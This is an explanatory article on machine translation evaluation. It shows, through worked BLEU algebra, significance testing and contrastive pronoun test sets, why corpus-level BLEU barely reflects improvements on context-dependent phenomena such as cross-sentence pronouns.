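# Why corpus-level BLEU can hide large gains on specific linguistic phenomena, and how evaluators detect them

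## Translation scores and words that depend on earlier sentences

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. To evaluate a system, developers have it translate a test set of texts that human translators have already translated. A program then compares the output with the human versions, called reference translations, and computes one aggregate score for the whole test set. For about two decades the usual score was BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the number of short word sequences that the output shares with the references.

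A system can improve greatly on a specific linguistic phenomenon while its BLEU score stays the same. In *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) compared two English–German systems that both scored 35.8 BLEU. On a test of pronoun choice, one was right in 50.8% of cases and the other in 83.4%. This contrastive test checks whether a model gives a correct translation a higher probability than a minimally altered wrong one. The better system also used the surrounding sentences, a benefit that the BLEU scores did not show.

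### What BLEU measures and what it decides

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 as a cheap, fast substitute for human judges. It compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, normally one to four. BLEU calculates the share of n-grams in the system's output that also occur in the reference translation, and lowers the score if the output is too short. The calculation doesn't take account of grammar or meaning. If the reference has "the talks collapsed" and the system writes "the negotiations failed", the only match is "the".

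BLEU is normally a corpus-level score, calculated from the total matches across all sentences in the test set rather than by scoring each sentence separately. The calculation does not check whether a sentence fits the one before it. For example, the 2022 English–German news and general-text test set that Post and Junczys-Dowmunt used has 2,037 lines from 181 documents. Shuffling those lines, along with their translations and references, would not change the BLEU score.

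Maruf, Saleh and Haffari (2019), in *A Survey on Document-level Neural Machine Translation*, call BLEU the de facto standard since 2002. Developers use such a score to choose between two versions of a system, and researchers use it to argue that a new design is worth the computation it needs. The second use matters most here because a system that processes more text needs more computation, so if BLEU hardly rises, the obvious decision is to drop the idea.

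Since about 2020, many researchers have also used learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX, which are neural models trained on human ratings to score translations. Some compare the output with a reference translation, and others compare it only with the source text.

### Words that need an earlier sentence

Until recently, most translation systems were sentence-level, meaning they translated each sentence with no record of the previous ones. This was practical because software pipelines process text line by line, short inputs need less computation, and a server can translate many separate sentences at once. It also works well enough for most sentences.

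Translating one sentence at a time fails when the sentence lacks information that its translation requires. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard illustration. A news text mentions that the European Central Bank "took an interest" in something, and the next sentence begins "It describes bitcoin as", followed by a quotation. English uses "it" for any thing or institution, but German uses *er*, *sie* or *es*, depending on the grammatical gender of the noun that the pronoun stands for. Here the noun is the feminine *Europäische Zentralbank*, so the German sentence must begin with *Sie*. The English sentence does not identify that noun, and *er* or *es* would also produce a grammatical German sentence, though an incorrect translation.

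A sentence-level system can then do little better than follow the frequencies in its training data. In the data that Müller and colleagues used, "it" corresponded to *es* about 33% of the time, to *sie* about 8% and to *er* about 6%. A system that follows these frequencies will tend to write *es*, which treats the bank as neuter.

The German pronoun for "it" has to match the gender of the German noun used earlier in the translation, so knowing the English noun may not be enough to choose the pronoun. "Hospital", for example, can be translated as *Krankenhaus*, which is neuter, or *Klinik*, which is feminine. A context-aware system, which also receives surrounding sentences, may therefore need its own earlier output as well as the earlier source text.

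The bank example is a case of coreference, in which two expressions refer to the same thing. The noun phrase a pronoun refers to is its antecedent, and when the antecedent is in another sentence, the link is called cross-sentence coreference. Researchers have tested this phenomenon most. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, found three others in English film and television subtitles and their machine translations into Russian.

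Deixis is the use of words whose meaning depends on the situation, such as who is speaking and to whom. One character says, "I didn't come to Simon's for you. I did that for me." Russian past-tense verbs used with "I" show the speaker's gender. The system made the speaker a woman in the first sentence (*prishla*, "came") and a man in the second (*sdelal*, "did").

Ellipsis is the omission of words that a listener can fill in. In "you saw what happened. We all did", "did" stands for "saw". Russian does not allow this particular omission, so the translation needs a verb, and the system wrongly supplied *khoteli* ("wanted").

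Lexical cohesion is the way repeated or related words tie a text together. In one example, the name Julia appears in two consecutive English sentences, but the Russian output has a form of *Dzhuliya* in the first and *Yuliya* in the second. Both are normal Russian versions of the name, but a viewer may well think they refer to different women.

Inconsistent translations of a name can escape notice because each one is acceptable when read alone. Maruf and colleagues show a paragraph of Chinese–English machine translation about a service for getting a badly parked car moved, and say it is hard to tell from human work. Further down the same text, the service's name changes from "Twitter Move Car" to "WeChat mobile" and then to "WeChat Move".

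Voita and colleagues also measured how often this happens. They translated 2,000 pairs of consecutive subtitle sentences with a sentence-level system and asked annotators to judge each sentence separately and then the two together. In 82% of pairs, the sentences were good both separately and together, and in 11% at least one sentence was bad by itself. In the remaining 7% (140 pairs), both sentences were good separately but wrong together, so a sentence-by-sentence check would have missed about two in five of the faulty pairs. The true share may be higher, since the annotators were told to reject a pair only if no further context could make it right. Subtitles are also full of "you", "I" and half-finished replies, so there is no reason to expect the same rate in a news article or a patent.

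Deixis accounted for 37% of the 140 pairs, ellipsis for 29% and lexical cohesion for 14%. Pronouns that refer back to a noun, which Voita and colleagues counted separately from other deixis, made up only 6%, or about eight cases in 2,000 pairs. Much of the literature on context in translation concerns these pronouns, but they were rare in this sample, so a score pooled over all of it could easily fail to reflect how well they are translated.

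Voita and colleagues point out that more consistent translation would not be expected to raise BLEU, even when inconsistency is common. Suppose the reference has *Dzhuliya* both times. A system that alternates between *Dzhuliya* and *Yuliya* matches the reference once. A consistent system matches twice if it uses *Dzhuliya* and not at all if it uses *Yuliya*. Over many names, the gains and losses roughly cancel, even though each text has become easier to follow.

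### Pronouns and flat scores in 2010

The complaint about BLEU predates neural translation. In 2010 the dominant method was statistical machine translation, which assembled sentences from phrase pairs counted in existing translations. Two groups tried that year to help such systems translate pronouns, and both found that BLEU scores did not change.

Le Nagard and Koehn (2010), in *Aiding Pronoun Translation with Co-Reference Resolution*, studied translation from English to French. They illustrated the problem with the public version of Google Translate. After "The window is open", it translated "It is blue" correctly with the feminine *elle*, but "It is black" wrongly with the masculine *il*. To address this, they used a coreference resolution program to find the English antecedent of each "it" and "they", looked up the gender of the French word for that antecedent, and replaced the pronoun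 with a labelled form, such as "it-feminine". They then trained the translation system on the labelled text. Its BLEU score was almost identical to that of the unmodified system. This did not surprise them, because they expected to change only a few words, though important ones for understanding the text.

In a manual count of pronouns, the new system again did no better than the old one, translating 40 of 59 correctly against 41, so the flat BLEU score was not hiding a gain. Pronoun translation did not improve because the coreference program labelled only 33 of the 59 pronouns correctly.

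A few months later, Hardmeier and Federico (2010) published *Modelling Pronominal Anaphora in Statistical Machine Translation*. They first checked by hand how one of their German–English systems translated 199 pronouns in news articles. It translated 61% of them suitably, but only 16 of the 49 feminine singular ones. They then built a remedy for the opposite direction, English to German. After the system translated an antecedent, their software passed the gender and number of the German word to the sentence containing the pronoun, where an extra component favoured pronouns that matched.

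BLEU stayed between 13.6 and 13.7 in all of Hardmeier and Federico's experiments. They had expected that a general-purpose score "may not be fully adequate" for such a narrow change, so they had devised a measure that compares only the words that correspond to pronouns. By that measure, the system translated "it" better than before. Recall, the share of the reference's translations of the word that the output reproduced, rose from 21.0% to 27.1% on a 2008 test set and from 21.8% to 25.1% on a 2009 one. The 2009 figures are the fairer test because the researchers had used the 2008 texts to choose the setting that worked best for pronouns. Both gains were statistically significant but modest, and the improved system still got most instances of "it" wrong.

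These two projects look the same from their BLEU scores alone. One had improved its pronouns a little and the other had not improved them at all, but it took a count of pronouns to tell which was which. A flat BLEU score can occur whether or not a system has made a real gain on a specific phenomenon.

Neural translation made this problem more pressing, because neural networks could take in earlier sentences without a separate coreference program. By 2018 there were several context-aware designs, but Müller and colleagues observed that the designs' moderate gains in BLEU did not seem to justify the extra computation. They argued that overall quality scores are "ill-equipped to measure gains from additional context", and built a test set of 12,000 pronouns to measure those gains directly.

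Five years later, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt still described the field as stuck, though they attributed this only partly to BLEU. In their account, the most immediate obstacle was training data, because the usual collections of translated text no longer recorded which sentences came from the same document. Cost was another obstacle. Evaluation made these problems worse, since researchers have little reason to rebuild a data pipeline for an improvement that does not appear in the results.

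### Where BLEU stands in 2025 and 2026

Many translation systems now use large language models, which train on long documents and can translate a whole document at once, so they usually have the earlier sentence that a pronoun depends on. The field's main public comparison of systems is the yearly evaluation campaign at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. According to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, most of the 36 participating teams used large language models, and the best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. The organisers handed out whole documents, but some models failed to translate them in one go, either because the text was too long or because they lost the paragraph breaks.

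The ranking no longer depends on BLEU. For half of the 30 language pairs, human annotators determine the official result, and they see each translation within its document. For most of these pairs, they mark each error as minor or major and then score the passage from 0 to 100. For English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, they use a more detailed scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics.

People cannot rate everything, so the organisers first select about 18 systems for each language pair with an automatic procedure, AutoRank. It combines the ratings of two language models acting as judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) with three learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi), and does not include BLEU. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the fewest resources, nobody has established that the learned metrics are reliable, so the organisers used chrF++, a relative of BLEU that counts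 matching sequences of characters along with single words and word pairs. They also used BLEU's four-word matches to estimate how much source text a system had copied into its output without translating it.

*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) invited entries in up to 20 language pairs and added instructions on how to translate each text. Measuring overlap with a reference is poorly suited to checking whether a system followed those instructions. The conference programme (WMT, 2026) also included one task for automated evaluation and another for test suites, which are collections of examples aimed at particular difficulties.

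It is harder to establish how many researchers still report BLEU. WMT's procedure reflects what the organisers of one campaign trust, and individual researchers can report whichever metrics they like. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt had good reason to be dissatisfied with BLEU, but they still reported it alongside COMET in 2023. BLEU takes very little computation and needs no neural model. It is also the only metric that allows comparison with most of the work the field published between 2002 and 2020, so researchers will probably keep reporting it for some time.

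## How little one corrected word changes BLEU

Researchers still report BLEU, so it is useful to know how much a given improvement can change the score. Correcting a few dozen pronouns raises it by a fraction of a point, which is usually too little to distinguish from chance and far too little to persuade anyone that the system has improved. A few lines of algebra show this.

### The formula

BLEU combines four precisions with a penalty for short output:

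BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the n-gram precision, which is cₙ, the number of n-grams in the output that match the reference, divided by tₙ, the total number of n-grams in the output. For example, p₁ is the share of single words that match, and p₄ is the share of four-word sequences that match. Both counts are totals over the whole test set, although each sentence can only match its own reference.

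The power of 1/4 turns the product into a geometric mean, in which only relative changes matter. Raising p₄ by 10%, from 0.17 to 0.187, has the same effect on BLEU as raising p₁ by 10%, from 0.64 to 0.704.

BLEU "clips" matches, so an n-gram can match only as often as it occurs in the reference. If the word "it" appears three times in an output sentence and once in the reference, BLEU counts one match. Without clipping, a system could raise its score by repeating common words.

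BP is the brevity penalty, which is needed because precision alone would favour a system that translated only the easy fragments and left out the rest. If the output has h words in total and the references have r, BP is 1 when h is at least r and e^(1 − r/h) when h is smaller. Output that is 1% too short therefore loses about 1% of its BLEU score.

### What one correction adds

Suppose a system translating into English writes "the board said he would wait until Friday", and a better system writes "it" instead of "he", as the reference does. The correction adds one matching word. That word also belongs to two 2-grams ("said it" and "it would"), three 3-grams and four 4-grams. A word belongs to at most n n-grams of length n, so one correction can add at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 matches.

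For n > 1, correcting one word usually adds fewer than n matched n-grams of length n, because the other words in each n-gram must match too. We can estimate how many it adds from the words that already match. If the test set has c₁ matched words and cₙ matched n-grams of length n, each containing n matched words, then a matched word belongs to an average of n × cₙ/c₁ matched n-grams of that length.

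Now suppose that k corrected words are like the average matched word. The number of matched n-grams then rises by k × n × cₙ/c₁, which as a fraction of cₙ is nk/c₁. The precisions p₁ to p₄ rise by k/c₁, 2k/c₁, 3k/c₁ and 4k/c₁. For small changes, the relative change in a geometric mean is the average of the relative changes in its parts, and the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5:

relative change in BLEU ≈ 2.5k/c₁

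The four precisions have dropped out, leaving only the number of corrected words and the number of words that matched already.

This approximation makes two main assumptions. The first is that the output keeps its length, so that BP and the totals tₙ do not change, which holds when one pronoun replaces another. The second is that the neighbours of the corrected words match the reference at the average rate. This may not hold, because pronouns often stand next to common verbs that are easy to match, or at the start of a sentence. A pronoun that opens its sentence, like the *Sie* that stands for the European Central Bank, belongs to only one n-gram of each length, so the factor falls from 2.5 to about 1.

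This also assumes that the wrong word matched nothing in the reference. BLEU ignores the position of single words, so a wrong *es* counts as a match if the reference has an unrelated *es* elsewhere in the sentence. Correcting it to *sie* then gains one single-word match and loses another.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test set of 3,000 sentences of 25 words each, a system's output has the same length as the references. Its precisions p₁ to p₄ are 0.64, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.17, which give a BLEU score of 31.9. These values are realistic. A Spanish–English system that Koehn (2004) tested in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* had a p₁ of 0.626, a p₄ of 0.147 and a BLEU score of 28.9.

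The 75,000 words include 150 pronouns whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. The old system gets 60 of them right (40%) and the new one gets 120 right (80%), while everything else stays the same.

| n-gram length | In the output | Matched before | Added, neighbours at the average rate | Added, all neighbours already matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 48,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 72,000 | 27,360 | 68 | 120 |
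| 3 | 69,000 | 17,250 | 65 | 180 |
| 4 | 66,000 | 11,220 | 56 | 240 |

With k = 60 and c₁ = 48,000, the relative change is 2.5 × 60/48,000, or about 0.3%. Doubling the number of correct pronouns therefore raises BLEU from 31.9 to about 32.0. The score could reach 32.2 at most, if every neighbouring word already matched.

At the average rate, a gain of one BLEU point requires about 600 corrected words, and this test set has only 150 of the relevant pronouns. A system that got all of them wrong would gain about 0.25 BLEU points by correcting every one.

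### Why the gain is so small

The gain is small partly because the pronouns are rare. The 150 pronouns make up 0.2% of the words, and the gain would be ten times as large if there were ten times as many. They could well be rarer in ordinary text. At the rate Voita and colleagues found in subtitles, 3,000 sentences would contain about six such pronoun errors, and fixing them would add 0.01 BLEU. A longer test set wouldn't increase the gain, because the number of other words grows in proportion to the number of pronouns.

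Better coreference can, however, produce a large BLEU gain. In *Coreference and Coherence in Neural Machine Translation*, Stojanovski and Fraser (2018) gave their models "oracle" signals, which are hints that a system would not have in normal use. On subtitles, the hints raised BLEU by up to 7.02 points for coreference and 1.89 for coherence. If the starting score were 30, a seven-point gain would take roughly one newly correct word for every dozen that already matched. This is conceivable in short lines of dialogue full of pronouns, particularly if the hints also improved other words, but news articles have far fewer pronouns. BLEU can therefore reflect improvements in coreference, but the size of the gain depends on how many words change.

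BLEU also gives every word the same weight, so a corrected pronoun counts for as much as a corrected "the", though the pronoun may determine who did what. Pryzant (2021), in *Repairing Pronouns in Translation with BERT-Based Post-Editing*, tested whether people weigh words this way. He translated Japanese texts into English with Google Translate and kept the translations with at least one pronoun error. He then corrected the pronouns by hand in one version, and in another left them alone and replaced random other segments with the corresponding words of the reference, at a rate chosen to give the same BLEU score.

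Professional bilingual raters compared each repaired version with the original on a five-point scale. They rated the pronoun repairs 0.57 points better (±0.13), while the random repairs made no clear difference (−0.17 ± 0.23), so edits with the same BLEU score differed considerably in their value to readers. The comparison somewhat favours the pronouns, because a hand-corrected pronoun fits its sentence, whereas pasting a piece of the reference into a differently worded sentence can make it awkward. Still, BLEU does not penalise this awkwardness.

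Pryzant also built a program that repaired pronouns automatically. On Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, it changed under 1% of the translations. On those translations alone, BLEU rose by 0.91, while raters judged them 21% better. Across all the translations, the gain in BLEU would have been around a hundredth of a point. In *Evaluating Pronominal Anaphora in Machine Translation*, Jwalapuram, Joty and colleagues (2019) likewise argue that BLEU is insensitive to context because only a few words change, even when people find the improvement substantial.

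The calculation so far assumed that the new system differed from the old one only in its pronouns, but a retrained system words many sentences differently. If it writes "begin" where the reference has "start", it loses a match without making an error. About 60 such paraphrases, or one in every 50 sentences, cancel the gain from 60 corrected pronouns. Shorter output can also cancel it. If the new output is 1% shorter than the references, which is a quarter of a word per sentence, the brevity penalty lowers the score by 0.3 BLEU, three times what the pronouns added.

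Differences of this sort are common. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, compared four pairs of English–German models and examined how the difference in BLEU would change if the two models exchanged their translations of a single sentence. It changed for 81% to 91% of sentences, because the models' wording differed in a way that affected BLEU. The 60 corrected pronouns would be in at most 2% of the sentences.

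BLEU can also rise for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon. *Pronoun-Targeted Fine-tuning for NMT with Hybrid Losses* (2020) describes models given extra training aimed at pronouns. It reports that a sentence-level system gained BLEU without translating pronouns better, probably because the system lacked the necessary context. The paper concludes that BLEU and pronoun quality do not correlate at all. That is too strong as a general rule, since a corrected pronoun does add matches, but it fairly describes cases where other changes are much larger.

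Finally, correcting a pronoun can lower BLEU when the reference uses a noun of a different gender. If the reference translates "hospital" as *Krankenhaus*, which takes *es*, and the output uses *Klinik*, which takes *sie*, a sentence-level system that wrongly writes *es* matches the reference, but a context-aware system that correctly writes *sie* does not.

Jwalapuram and colleagues' user study gives some idea of how often a pronoun that differs from the reference is acceptable. They replaced one pronoun in each of a set of English reference translations with a different one that a real system had produced. Participants preferred the reference in 80% to 86% of cases, depending on the source language, and otherwise preferred the substitute or found the two equally good. In one example from Chinese, an athlete "didn't want to say this was my last race", and "that" would do just as well as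 "this".

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn concluded in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They hoped this conclusion would lead researchers to revisit ideas they had dropped because BLEU had not improved.

These causes have different remedies. More reference translations would cover some of the valid alternatives, but pronouns would be as rare as before. Weighting pronouns more heavily would address the equal weighting, but BLEU would still penalize *Klinik* where the reference has *Krankenhaus*. Cancellation matters most for statistical testing, because the small rewordings that can cancel a gain also make it hard to distinguish the gain from chance.

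### Telling a gain from chance

A test set is a sample, so another 3,000 sentences would have given both systems slightly different scores, and perhaps a different winner. Koehn showed how large this variation can be by cutting a test set of 30,000 sentences into 100 consecutive blocks of 300. A single Spanish–English system scored from 21 to 37 BLEU, depending on the block. When he instead took each sample of 300 from across the whole test set, the range narrowed to between 27 and 31, because neighbouring sentences tend to be similarly easy or hard.

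For an average, such as the mean of human ratings, a textbook formula gives the margin of error. It does not work for BLEU, which isn't an average of sentence scores. Koehn's solution was bootstrap resampling, which uses the test set itself as a stand-in for the supply of all possible sentences. To compare two systems, an evaluator does the following:

1. Translate the test set once with each system.
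2. Draw sentences from it at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some sentences will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Compute both systems' BLEU scores on this sample and note which is higher.
4. Repeat the last two steps about 1,000 times.

If one system scores higher in at least 95% of the samples, the difference counts as statistically significant at the usual level. Each sample uses the same sentences for both systems, so an easy sample raises both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

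Koehn checked this procedure against scores on the full 30,000 sentences, which he took as close to the truth. For two systems that differed by 2.0 points on the full set, the method identified the better one in 65 of 100 samples of 300 sentences, and in every sample of 3,000. For two systems that differed by 0.5 points, it identified the better one in 12 of 100 samples of 300 sentences, picked the wrong one in one sample, and was inconclusive in the other 87. With 3,000 sentences, it detected the difference in three of ten samples. Ten samples is not many, but the method missed the difference in most of them, even though 0.5 points is five times the gap in the worked example.

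A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers commonly want at least 80%. Card and colleagues estimated the power of BLEU comparisons by simulation. They recorded how much exchanging two models' translations of each sentence changed the BLEU difference between the models, fitted a probability distribution to those changes, and drew thousands of artificial test sets from it. With 2,000 sentences, a typical size, a true difference of one BLEU point was statistically significant about 75% of the time.

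Their model can also be applied to smaller gains. It implies that the measured difference in BLEU has a standard error of about

b₀ × √((1 − P₀)/2m)

where m is the number of sentences, P₀ is the share of sentences whose exchange has no effect, and b₀ describes how widely the other effects scatter. The averages over the four pairs of models are 0.125 for P₀ and 25.8 for b₀. (For 2,000 sentences and a one-point difference, these values reproduce the 75%.) For 3,000 sentences, the standard error is 0.31 BLEU, and a difference must reach about twice that, or 0.6, to be significant.

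A true gain of 0.1 BLEU therefore has about a 5% chance of showing up as a significant improvement and about a 1% chance of showing up as a significant loss. In the best case, a gain of 0.3, the chance of a significant improvement is about one in six. Detecting a gain of 0.1 with 80% power would require a test set of around 230,000 sentences.

Small experiments can also exaggerate the gains they detect. If only differences above 0.6 BLEU are significant, a true gain of 0.1 that happens to pass the test will look at least six times as large as it is. Card and colleagues warn about this exaggeration in underpowered experiments generally. Low power is therefore a reason to distrust an isolated report that context improved BLEU by a point, as well as a reason not to read much into an unchanged score.

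The noise in this calculation comes from comparing models that word most sentences differently, so chance is a serious obstacle when someone retrains a system with more context. It is hardly an obstacle when a program edits only the pronouns of an existing translation, because the unchanged sentences add no noise. If such a program corrects 60 pronouns and spoils none, its output will score higher than the original on practically every resampled test set, and its gain of 0.1 BLEU will be highly significant.

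Statistical significance alone would not settle much, though. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post on machine translation evaluation, warns that it can be "laughably easy" to reach significance with the bootstrap. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, showed part of the reason by scoring the same pairs of systems on larger and larger test sets. The difference in score stayed roughly constant, while the p-value, which is the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, kept falling. With a large enough test set, even a difference too small for readers to notice can be statistically significant.

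### How large a difference people notice

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) compared the BLEU differences within 1,362 pairs of systems with human ratings from the 2019 WMT campaign. When one system scored one to two points higher, the raters confirmed the improvement only about half the time, although researchers have long treated a gain of that size as real. Even when the difference was three to five points, the raters judged about a quarter of the pairs to be similar in quality.

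Mathur and colleagues found that when the bootstrap showed no significant difference in BLEU, human ratings still showed one system to be better in half of the pairs. The lack of a significant BLEU difference was therefore very weak evidence that two systems were equally good. Mathur and colleagues add that a threshold for BLEU gains would have to be meaninglessly low to avoid rejecting good ideas, and enormous to admit only real improvements.

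Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) collected 2.3 million human judgements of single sentences from 4,380 systems for *To Ship or Not to Ship*. In 74.6% of 3,344 system pairs, the human raters preferred the system with the higher BLEU score. In 203 pairs, they significantly preferred the system with the lower score. The median BLEU gap in those 203 pairs was 1.3 points, which many papers would have reported as an improvement for the system the raters liked less.

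When the researchers counted only the pairs with a significant difference in BLEU under bootstrap testing, BLEU's agreement with the raters rose to 83.4%. However, the raters saw a significant difference in 27.4% of the remaining pairs.

In 2024, Kocmi and a partly different team turned such comparisons into a conversion table. They sorted 6,530 pairs of systems by their difference in BLEU, calculated for groups of 300 similar differences how often BLEU and the raters agreed, and fitted a smooth curve. Their estimates, averaged over all languages, are as follows:

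| Difference in BLEU | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.52 | 55% |
| 0.78 | 60% |
| 1.06 | 65% |
| 1.39 | 70% |
| 1.79 | 75% |
| 2.34 | 80% |
| 3.35 | 85% |

BLEU did not reach 90% agreement at any difference, even at six points, and at 0.27 points it did no better than chance. The exact figure depends partly on the type of curve chosen, which starts at half of its maximum when the difference is zero and so begins below 50%. But a gain of 0.1 is clearly too small for BLEU to give useful information about which system people prefer. So is a gain of 0.25, the most that the system in the worked example could achieve at the average rate by translating all 150 of its pronouns correctly.

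The averages combine two kinds of comparison with very different results. A gain of 2 BLEU matched the human ranking about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the two systems. Adding context to an existing system is closer to the first kind, but in the worked example a gain of 2 points would take about 1,200 corrected words, eight times the number of pronouns to correct.

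These percentages may be different for current systems, because almost none of the systems in the 2024 data used large language models. The studies also treat human ratings as the truth. In the 2021 data, the raters judged randomly drawn sentences, and a rater who doesn't see the preceding sentence can't know that *es* should have been *sie*. The percentages describe agreement about general quality. On a phenomenon that depends on context, the raters may have missed the same gains that BLEU doesn't reflect.

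The 2021 data also weakly suggest that Microsoft rejected some better systems because of BLEU. Its developers normally sent a new version to human raters only if its BLEU score had improved. Among 161 pairs of successive internal versions that differed significantly in human ratings, BLEU scores matched the raters' ranking 99.4% of the time, more than any other metric. Among 246 comparisons with other companies' systems, which nobody had selected by BLEU, they matched 90.7% of the time, and BLEU was among the weaker metrics.

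Kocmi and colleagues suspect that BLEU did so well on the internal versions because the ones it would have misjudged never reached the raters. They call this indirect evidence and note that the selected pairs may instead have been easy for every metric to rank. Their suspicion is plausible, since a version with much better pronouns but an unchanged BLEU score would not have been selected for rating.

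### The same gain counted on the pronouns

The 60 corrections in the worked example look very different to somebody who scores only the 150 pronouns. Accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, and the usual test for two systems on the same items, which Card and colleagues describe, is McNemar's test. It ignores the items that both systems get right and those that both get wrong. If b is the number of pronouns that only the new system gets right, and d the number that only the old one gets right, the test statistic is

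χ² = (b − d)²/(b + d)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

In the example, b − d is 60. If the new system corrects 70 pronouns and spoils 10, χ² is 3,600/80, or 45. The least favourable split that the accuracies allow is 90 corrected and 30 spoiled, which gives a χ² of 30. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in ten million comparisons. A sample of 150 is therefore enough to clearly detect the 60-word gain, which would need some 230,000 sentences to show up reliably in BLEU.

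The test works so much better because it leaves out nearly everything that varies for other reasons. Changes to the other 74,850 words don't affect the result.

A sample of 150 pronouns is small enough that only large gains are easy to detect. Even a rise in accuracy of 10 percentage points, or 15 pronouns, may not be significant. If the new system corrects 25 pronouns and spoils 10, χ² is 6.4 and the gain is significant. If it corrects 40 and spoils 25, the net gain is the same, but χ² is only 3.5 and the gain is not significant. For WNLI, a language-understanding benchmark with 147 test items, Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one, at 94.5% accuracy, by 5.26 points for a test to have 80% power. Detecting a gain of two or three points in pronoun accuracy requires many more than 150 pronouns.

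McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. Pronouns in one article often refer to the same noun, so a system that gets the gender of *Zentralbank* wrong may fail on all of them. 150 pronouns from ten articles therefore carry less information than 150 from 150 articles. Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole documents instead of single sentences. Neither McNemar's test nor the bootstrap measures the variation between training runs. The same design trained from a different random start may do better or worse on pronouns, and evaluators need a second run to see by how much. An evaluator who tests many phenomena will also find some significant differences by chance.

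Deciding which of the 150 pronouns are right is harder. Checking them against the reference is quick, but the problem with *Klinik* and *Krankenhaus* applies here too, and in a sample this small each wrong judgment changes accuracy by two thirds of a percentage point.

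## Contrastive tests: can the model tell a right translation from a wrong one?

The problem with *Klinik* and *Krankenhaus* disappears if the evaluator, rather than the system, chooses the noun. In a contrastive test, the model receives a finished translation of the earlier sentence and several versions of the next one, which differ only in the pronoun. The evaluator checks which version the model assigns the highest probability. If the earlier sentence has *Klinik*, only *sie* can be right, so nobody has to judge any output.

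### How the test works

A neural translation model writes a sentence one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for everything it could write next, given the source text and the words so far. It can do the same calculation for a translation that somebody else wrote, which makes the following procedure possible:

1. Take a source sentence with its context, and a correct human translation of both.
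2. Copy the translated sentence and change only the word at issue, plus any words that must agree with it.
3. Give the model the source text, the translated context and one version of the sentence, and record the probability of each word in that version.
4. Combine these probabilities into a score, and repeat for the other versions.
5. Count the item as correct if the unaltered translation has the highest score.

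Accuracy is the share of correct items. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, give the usual score for a version with n words, y₁ to yₙ:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

X is the source text, together with any context that the model can use. Dividing by n stops the score from favouring short versions.

ContraPro, a pronoun test set by Müller and colleagues, includes the film subtitle "It could get tangled in your hair". The sentence before it mentions a bat, which in German is the feminine *Fledermaus*, so the correct translation is *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen*. The two altered versions begin with *Er* and *Es*. All three are good German sentences, and a sentence-level system would give them the same three scores if the earlier sentence had mentioned a twig (*Zweig*, masculine).

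*How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) is an early example of the method in translation. Researchers had already tried it on monolingual language models. Sennrich wrote rules that put one error at a time into German reference translations, such as a plural verb after a singular subject or a missing "not", and produced about 97,000 pairs of correct and incorrect translations.

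He then trained three systems, which scored between 26.0 and 26.7 BLEU on the 2016 news test set but had different weaknesses. The two that generated German letter by letter did better on unfamiliar names, with 98.6% and 98.3% against 96.1%. The third, which generated longer pieces, did better when a verb had to agree with a subject more than 15 words away, with 90.7% against 85.2% and 82.3%.

### Pronouns with an antecedent in an earlier sentence

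Sennrich's errors are all visible within one sentence. *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues, 2017) tests the use of context with 200 handwritten pairs of French translations, in 50 blocks of four. In one block, the English is "Oh, I hate flies. Look, there's another one!" followed by "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you." Each of the four pairs uses a different French noun for "flies": *mouches* (feminine), *moucherons* (masculine), *araignées* (feminine) or *papillons* (masculine). The last two mean "spiders" and "butterflies", but the pronoun for "it" must still agree with the noun, so it must be *la* after a feminine noun and *le* after a masculine one.

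The sentence to be scored is the same in all four items, so a sentence-level system gives the same pronoun the higher score each time. It is right exactly twice and scores 50%, however good it is otherwise.

Bawden and colleagues also measured BLEU on subtitles from four film genres. One of their context-aware models, S-HIER, processes the previous English sentence in a separate part of the network. It gained 0.7 BLEU on comedies, 0.5 on fantasy films and 1.0 on horror films, and lost 0.2 on crime films. Its pronoun accuracy was 50%. A simpler model, which joined the previous and current English sentences and translated them together, had almost the same average BLEU gain but a pronoun accuracy of 63.5%. The best model, S-HIER-TO-2, processes its input as S-HIER does but translates both sentences. Its pronoun accuracy was 72.5%, and it gained between 0.7 and 1.6 BLEU.

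S-HIER may have used the context despite scoring 50%. The earlier English sentence is the same throughout a block, so a model that cannot see its French translation cannot tell the four items apart. Such a model might usually choose the right pronoun for the noun in its own translation, but this test would not measure that. Still, S-HIER achieved its higher BLEU scores without being able to follow a French antecedent, which correct pronouns ultimately depend on.

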